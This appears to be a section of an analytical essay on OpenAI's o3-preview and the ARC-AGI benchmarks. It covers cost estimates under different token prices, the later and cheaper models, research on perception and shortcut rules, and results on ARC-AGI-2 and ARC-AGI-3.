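OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so every dollar figure for it multiplies the model's tokens by the price of something else. On the day of the announcement ARC Prize put the six-sample run on the public evaluation set at $6,677, a figure that Willison recorded on his blog. For 111 million tokens, that is $60 per million, which was OpenAI's price for o1's output. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1, at $600 per million. In December 2025 it changed again, to o3-pro's $80. The semi-private runs come out very differently at the three prices:

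| Assumed price per million tokens | Six samples, per task | Six samples, all 100 tasks | 1,024 samples, per task | 1,024 samples, all 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $20 | $2,010 | $3,420 | $342,000 |
| $600 | $201 | $20,100 | $34,200 | $3.42 million |
| $80 | $27 | $2,680 | $4,560 | $456,000 |

The public leaderboard had a $10,000 cost limit, so whether o3-preview qualified depends on the price used per million tokens. The six-sample run would have cost twice the limit at $600, but well under it at $60 or $80.

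ARC Prize's results table now seems to mix two of these prices. It gives $66,772 for the six-sample run on the public evaluation set, ten times the original figure, which suggests that nobody updated the entry when the price fell from $600 to $80. At $80 the run would cost $8,880. In the table, the larger public run costs 11 times as much as the six-sample run, though it used 86 times as many tokens. *ARC-AGI-2*, the 2025 paper on the successor test, gives two other estimates, $200 and $20,000 per task. The $200 estimate fits the o1-pro price, but the $20,000 estimate doesn't fit any of the three prices.

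ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. On the lowest estimate, o3-preview's six-sample run cost four times as much per task as a person, and the 1,024-sample run cost nearly 700 times as much. At the o1-pro price, the larger run cost almost 7,000 times as much. These estimates use retail prices, which may not be close to what OpenAI spent on computing. Token counts are a better guide to how much computing the model used, and they don't change when OpenAI revises its prices.

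### Cheaper scores since then

By December 2025, a model could beat the 1,024-sample run at far lower cost. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reported that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at roughly 1/390 of o3-preview's cost. That ratio seems to assume the $80 price for the old run, which would put the new cost at about $12 per task. At o1-pro's price, the old run would have cost about 2,900 times as much as the new one.

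Costs then fell much further. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that a DeepSeek model from July 2026 scored 89.0% on the semi-private set at two cents per task. As of 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed several models at 98.5%, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but did not give their costs. That is about as well as people do at their best; Chollet and colleagues report that two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

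| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, six samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $27 at the $80 price |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 at the $80 price |
| Released o3, high effort | June 2025 | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | about $12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 89.0% | $0.02 |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | not listed |

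The DeepSeek model costs two cents per puzzle, less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the estimate for o3-preview's larger run and far less than a person. Any argument in 2024 that AI could solve these puzzles only by spending thousands of dollars on each was therefore true only for a time. ARC Prize had predicted this in its announcement, advising readers to plan for such abilities to compete with human work fairly soon.

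The later models' low-cost success is much weaker evidence of what o3-preview could have done without training on the public tasks. Those models had up to two more years of published puzzles, solutions and commentary to learn from, and The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that laboratories now tune their systems to ARC's particular logic. The semi-private tasks have also been sent to many more companies' servers since 2024. These changes make a 98.5% score today, if anything, harder to interpret than o3-preview's 75.7% was.

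The cost per task also leaves out training. A company can spend heavily on teaching a model the ideas behind these puzzles and then produce each answer cheaply. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, that preparation would count against the model. Vakde's 67 cents covers both the training and the answers for the whole public evaluation set. By Chollet's standard, that may be more impressive efficiency, even though Vakde's model solved fewer than half of the tasks.

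## Evidence on how o3 solved the puzzles

ARC Prize published the prompt and o3-preview's attempts from the larger run on the public tasks, but not its chains of thought, so researchers have had to infer the model's method from its mistakes and from experiments on other models.

### Grid size and perception

Days after the announcement, Mikel Bober-Irizar, writing as anokas in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, sorted the 400 public evaluation tasks by the total number of cells in their demonstration grids. o3-preview had solved 366 of them in the larger run, but its success rate fell as the grids grew. Earlier models did well on the smallest tasks and struggled above about 512 cells, while o3-preview's limit was perhaps 4,096 cells.

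Most tasks have around 1,024 cells, which is between those two limits. A model whose limit rises above that size can suddenly solve many more tasks, even if it is no better at working out rules. Bober-Irizar thought this might explain part of o3's jump in score.

He compared the models with the people LeGris and colleagues had tested, whose success did not depend on grid size. o3-preview did better than the average participant on small tasks and worse on the largest, probably because a language model reads a grid as one long line of digits. Two cells that touch vertically can be 60 tokens apart, and a full-sized answer can take 1,800 tokens. In several of its failures, o3-preview seemed to have the right idea but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size.

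A simple calculation shows how strongly size can matter when one wrong cell spoils an answer. Suppose a model knows the rule but gets each cell wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. It then completes a grid of *n* cells perfectly with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ:

| Error rate per cell | 10 by 10 grid | 20 by 20 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 67% |

Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only an illustration. But they show that a model could go from failing nearly all the larger puzzles to solving most of them just by making fewer slips.

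Bober-Irizar also tried to separate the effect of a puzzle's size from that of its difficulty. He duplicated every row and column, which quadruples the number of cells but leaves the idea behind the rule much the same. He tested o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, on 57 tasks that ARC Prize had recorded it solving. It solved 39 of them (68%) again on the first try, but only 8 of those 39 (21%) after he enlarged them. The gap between these rates makes luck an unlikely explanation.

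He could not run the enlargement test on o3 because he had no access to it. The only evidence for o3-preview is the correlation between puzzle size and failure, which could have another explanation, since bigger puzzles may also contain more objects or need more steps. The human results are evidence against that explanation, but they don't rule it out, because people can see at a glance a pattern that a model has to piece together digit by digit.

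If Bober-Irizar is right, ARC-AGI-1 understated how well earlier models could reason and exaggerated o3's advance. Those models already solved unfamiliar puzzles when the grids were small, which fits poorly with Chollet's theory that they could not build new programs. Chollet's supporters could answer that relating distant parts of a problem is a large part of reasoning. Bober-Irizar conceded that it is reasonable to expect an AGI to cope with larger grids.

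*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem in models that take pictures as input. The researchers had a model describe each picture in words, one at a time so that it could not compare inputs with outputs. Then they gave a model the descriptions along with the pictures and asked it to solve the puzzle. On Mini-ARC, a set of smaller and simpler ARC-style puzzles, this raised GPT-4o's score from 8.05% to 20.13%. With descriptions by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o reached 32.89%, almost matching the 34.22% that Claude scored alone. The researchers also examined failures on three sets of puzzles and attributed about 80% of them to misperception.

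That 80% probably overstates the role of perception. Wang and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest mistake, so a misread grid counted only as a perception error, even if the model would also have reasoned wrongly. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC tasks, the descriptions reduced GPT-4o's perception errors from 39 to 24, but its errors in inferring the rule rose from 4 to 9, and it still failed 37 tasks. The descriptions also had to include any patterns in the grid, and spotting patterns is arguably part of the reasoning.

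One result from Wang and colleagues fits Chollet's view better. GPT-4o scored 31.54% when given o1's descriptions, but o1 working alone scored 52.03%. The extra 20 points could come from better reasoning, although Wang and colleagues suspect that o1 had been trained on Mini-ARC. They tested neither o3 nor ARC-AGI-1 itself, and o3-preview took only text, so their results make Bober-Irizar's explanation somewhat more plausible but don't confirm it.

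### The rules behind the answers

Mitchell had wanted to know whether o3 used concepts it could apply elsewhere. She and her colleagues later asked the released o3 to state its rule along with each answer. Their paper, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), used ConceptARC, a collection of 160 simple puzzles with three test grids each. Every puzzle illustrates one of 16 concepts, such as "above and below" or "inside and outside", so the researchers knew which idea a solver should find.

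At medium effort, o3 was at least as accurate as the people it was compared with. Given the grids as text, it got 77.1% of the 480 test grids right in a single attempt, while people working from pictures got 73%.

The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the demonstrations but relied on something else, and those that did not fit the demonstrations. When four annotators separately classified a sample of 192 rules, any two of them agreed about 85% of the time on average. When o3 could also write and run Python code, it got 75.6% of the grids right. About 27% of those correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's correct answers.

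For an "above and below" puzzle, one of o3's unintended rules was to find the colour with the largest number, look straight up from each cell of that colour, and overwrite cells of the other colour. The numbers are arbitrary labels for colours, and the larger one happened to mark the right colour in both demonstrations. Swapping the labels would not change the puzzle a person sees, but it would make o3's rule pick the wrong colour.

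Rules that fitted every demonstration but missed the intended idea also accounted for many of o3's failures. In the runs with Python, such rules accompanied 52% of its wrong answers. One would expect this from a system that accepts any rule that fits, which is roughly how Pfister and Jud thought o3 worked.

On these simple puzzles, the released o3 found the intended rule but misapplied it in only 9% of its wrong answers, which limits how much Bober-Irizar's explanation can account for. But o3 did worst on puzzles that require removing stray cells and reproducing everything else, scoring 47% against 89% for people. On counting puzzles, whose answers are often tiny, it scored 80% against 61% for people. Beger and colleagues took this as a sign that models have trouble producing complex grids.

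The human figure of 7% is uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. Leaving those rules out raises the figure to 9%. If all of them had been unintended or wrong, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the true gap could be smaller than the reported one. People also saw the puzzles as pictures, so they had no colour numbers to exploit. Nobody has tested whether they would use the same shortcuts when working from text.

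o3 with Python gave both the right answer and the intended rule for 55% of all 480 test grids (0.756 × 0.727). People did so for between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of the unclassified rules were right. By this measure people probably did better, but o3 was not far behind.

A stated rule is also imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer. o3's rules described the grids it produced 98% of the time, but o3 gave them as part of the answer, and they may not summarise the chain of thought that came before. The rules varied between runs too. When the researchers ran 48 test grids three times without Python, o3's rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54% of cases, though the overall share of rules in each category changed little.

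The pattern reversed when o3 received the puzzles as images. With Python, it produced the right grid 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. About half of its attempts contained a visual error, such as misjudging the grid's dimensions. Without Python, it produced the right grid 5.6% of the time. For images, a score based on correct grids therefore understates how often o3 found the intended rule, as Wang and colleagues would expect.

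These results justify Mitchell's suspicion that a model can produce a correct grid without grasping the concept. They also give Chollet's side a good reply, because nearly three quarters of o3's correct text answers came with the intended rule. A system that only exploited accidental patterns in the demonstrations would not manage that. The percentages do not apply directly to o3-preview, which was a different model.

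ConceptARC is also simpler than ARC-AGI-1, whose tasks may allow fewer shortcuts. Beger and colleagues ran a preliminary check on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set with a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0. Accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. Since the change leaves every puzzle's rule intact, they concluded that GPT-5.2 relied too heavily on the standard digits because of its training on ARC tasks.

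That suspicion is reasonable, but the experiment can't rule out that the symbols are simply harder for language models to process, since the models encounter grids of numbers often and grids of punctuation hardly ever. GPT-5.2 still solved almost two thirds of the tasks in the unfamiliar notation, slightly more than the 60.2% that people averaged on the same set with two attempts. The test would be more informative about the December 2024 score if someone had run it on o3-preview.

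### Harder tests in the same format

If o3-preview could reason well about unfamiliar problems, some of that ability should have carried over to new grid puzzles, but Chollet expected it to carry over poorly. In the announcement, he predicted that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, the successor test, even with a lot of computing, while a smart person could score over 95% without training.

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025. It uses the same coloured grids, but a task may involve several interacting rules, a rule that changes with context, or shapes that stand for something. Using tasks shared by the two tests, ARC Prize (2025) estimated at launch that o3-preview would score about 4% in its six-sample setup. It said the model might reach 15–20% with thousands of dollars of computing per task. The released o3 scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium when ARC Prize tested it a month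 later.

Chollet's prediction was right, and if anything it overestimated o3. The new tasks were not much harder for people, who averaged 60%, compared with 64.2% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Each ARC-AGI-2 task had been solved by at least two people within two attempts. The sharp drop in o3's score is strong evidence that its skill was narrow, in line with Pfister and Jud's view. It also fits Chollet's claim in January 2025 that o3 had some fluid intelligence but not necessarily much.

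o3's defenders can object that ARC Prize built the new test to defeat models of this kind. It studied where reasoning models failed and designed tasks around those weaknesses. It also removed every task that a program in the 2020 competition had solved, because such tasks were open to brute force. A low score was therefore partly a result of how ARC Prize chose the tasks. It shows that o3 had serious weaknesses, but not how often they would matter on puzzles that nobody had selected for this purpose.

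In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues reviewed 82 approaches and reported that scores fell by half to two thirds between the two tests, whatever the type of system. They saw this as a fundamental weakness in combining rules. But by their own figures, Claude Opus 4.6 lost only about a quarter of its score, and the best models have since almost closed the gap. The latest two rows below come from ARC Prize's results page.

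| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, six samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | about 4% (estimate) |
| Released o3, medium effort | April 2025 | 53% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

Later reasoning models have scored higher than o3's roughly 3%, so whatever limited o3 was not a permanent limit on such models. It is less clear whether the later models reason better in general or have become good at this type of puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues concluded that they could not separate the effect of better reasoning from the effects of leaked data and tuning for the test.

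In its review of that year's results, ARC Prize (2025) explained how training on ARC data could raise newer models' scores even on hidden tasks. A model that has trained on many public tasks and can adapt a little will do well on hidden tasks that closely resemble them, without any broader ability. ARC-AGI-2 is especially open to this because ARC Prize designed the benchmark's public and hidden evaluation sets to match, so that scores would be comparable. ARC Prize could not tell whether developers had deliberately trained on ARC data, but it still considered the advance in reasoning real.

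Part of the gain on ARC-AGI-2 came from trying and checking more candidate rules. A group called Poetiq wrote a program that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro refine its solutions repeatedly. Without changing the model, the program raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per task. This supports Pfister and Jud's point that these puzzles are much easier when a solver can test a rule on the demonstrations. Chollet can reply that refining an idea in response to its failures is what he means by searching for a program.

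### A new format

A better test of generality is to change the format. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the actions do and what the goal is. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI systems scored below 1%. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. As with o3, a high score on one test carried over poorly to the next. But the games also require exploration and memory, so GPT-5.6's low score doesn't prove that it was bad at inferring rules.

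Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its best score was 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, where the model keeps only the notes it writes. With its reasoning preserved and effort set to maximum, it needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure of learning efficiency even after AI systems could finish the games.

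ARC Prize called GPT-6's result on the games "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not AGI, since the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals. Still, success in a new format is better evidence of general ability than a few more points on coloured-grid puzzles. It strengthens the case that the line of models Chollet praised in 2024 would lead to important progress. It can't show that o3-preview already had the same ability, because GPT-6 came almost two years later and OpenAI never released o3-preview for anyone to test on the games.
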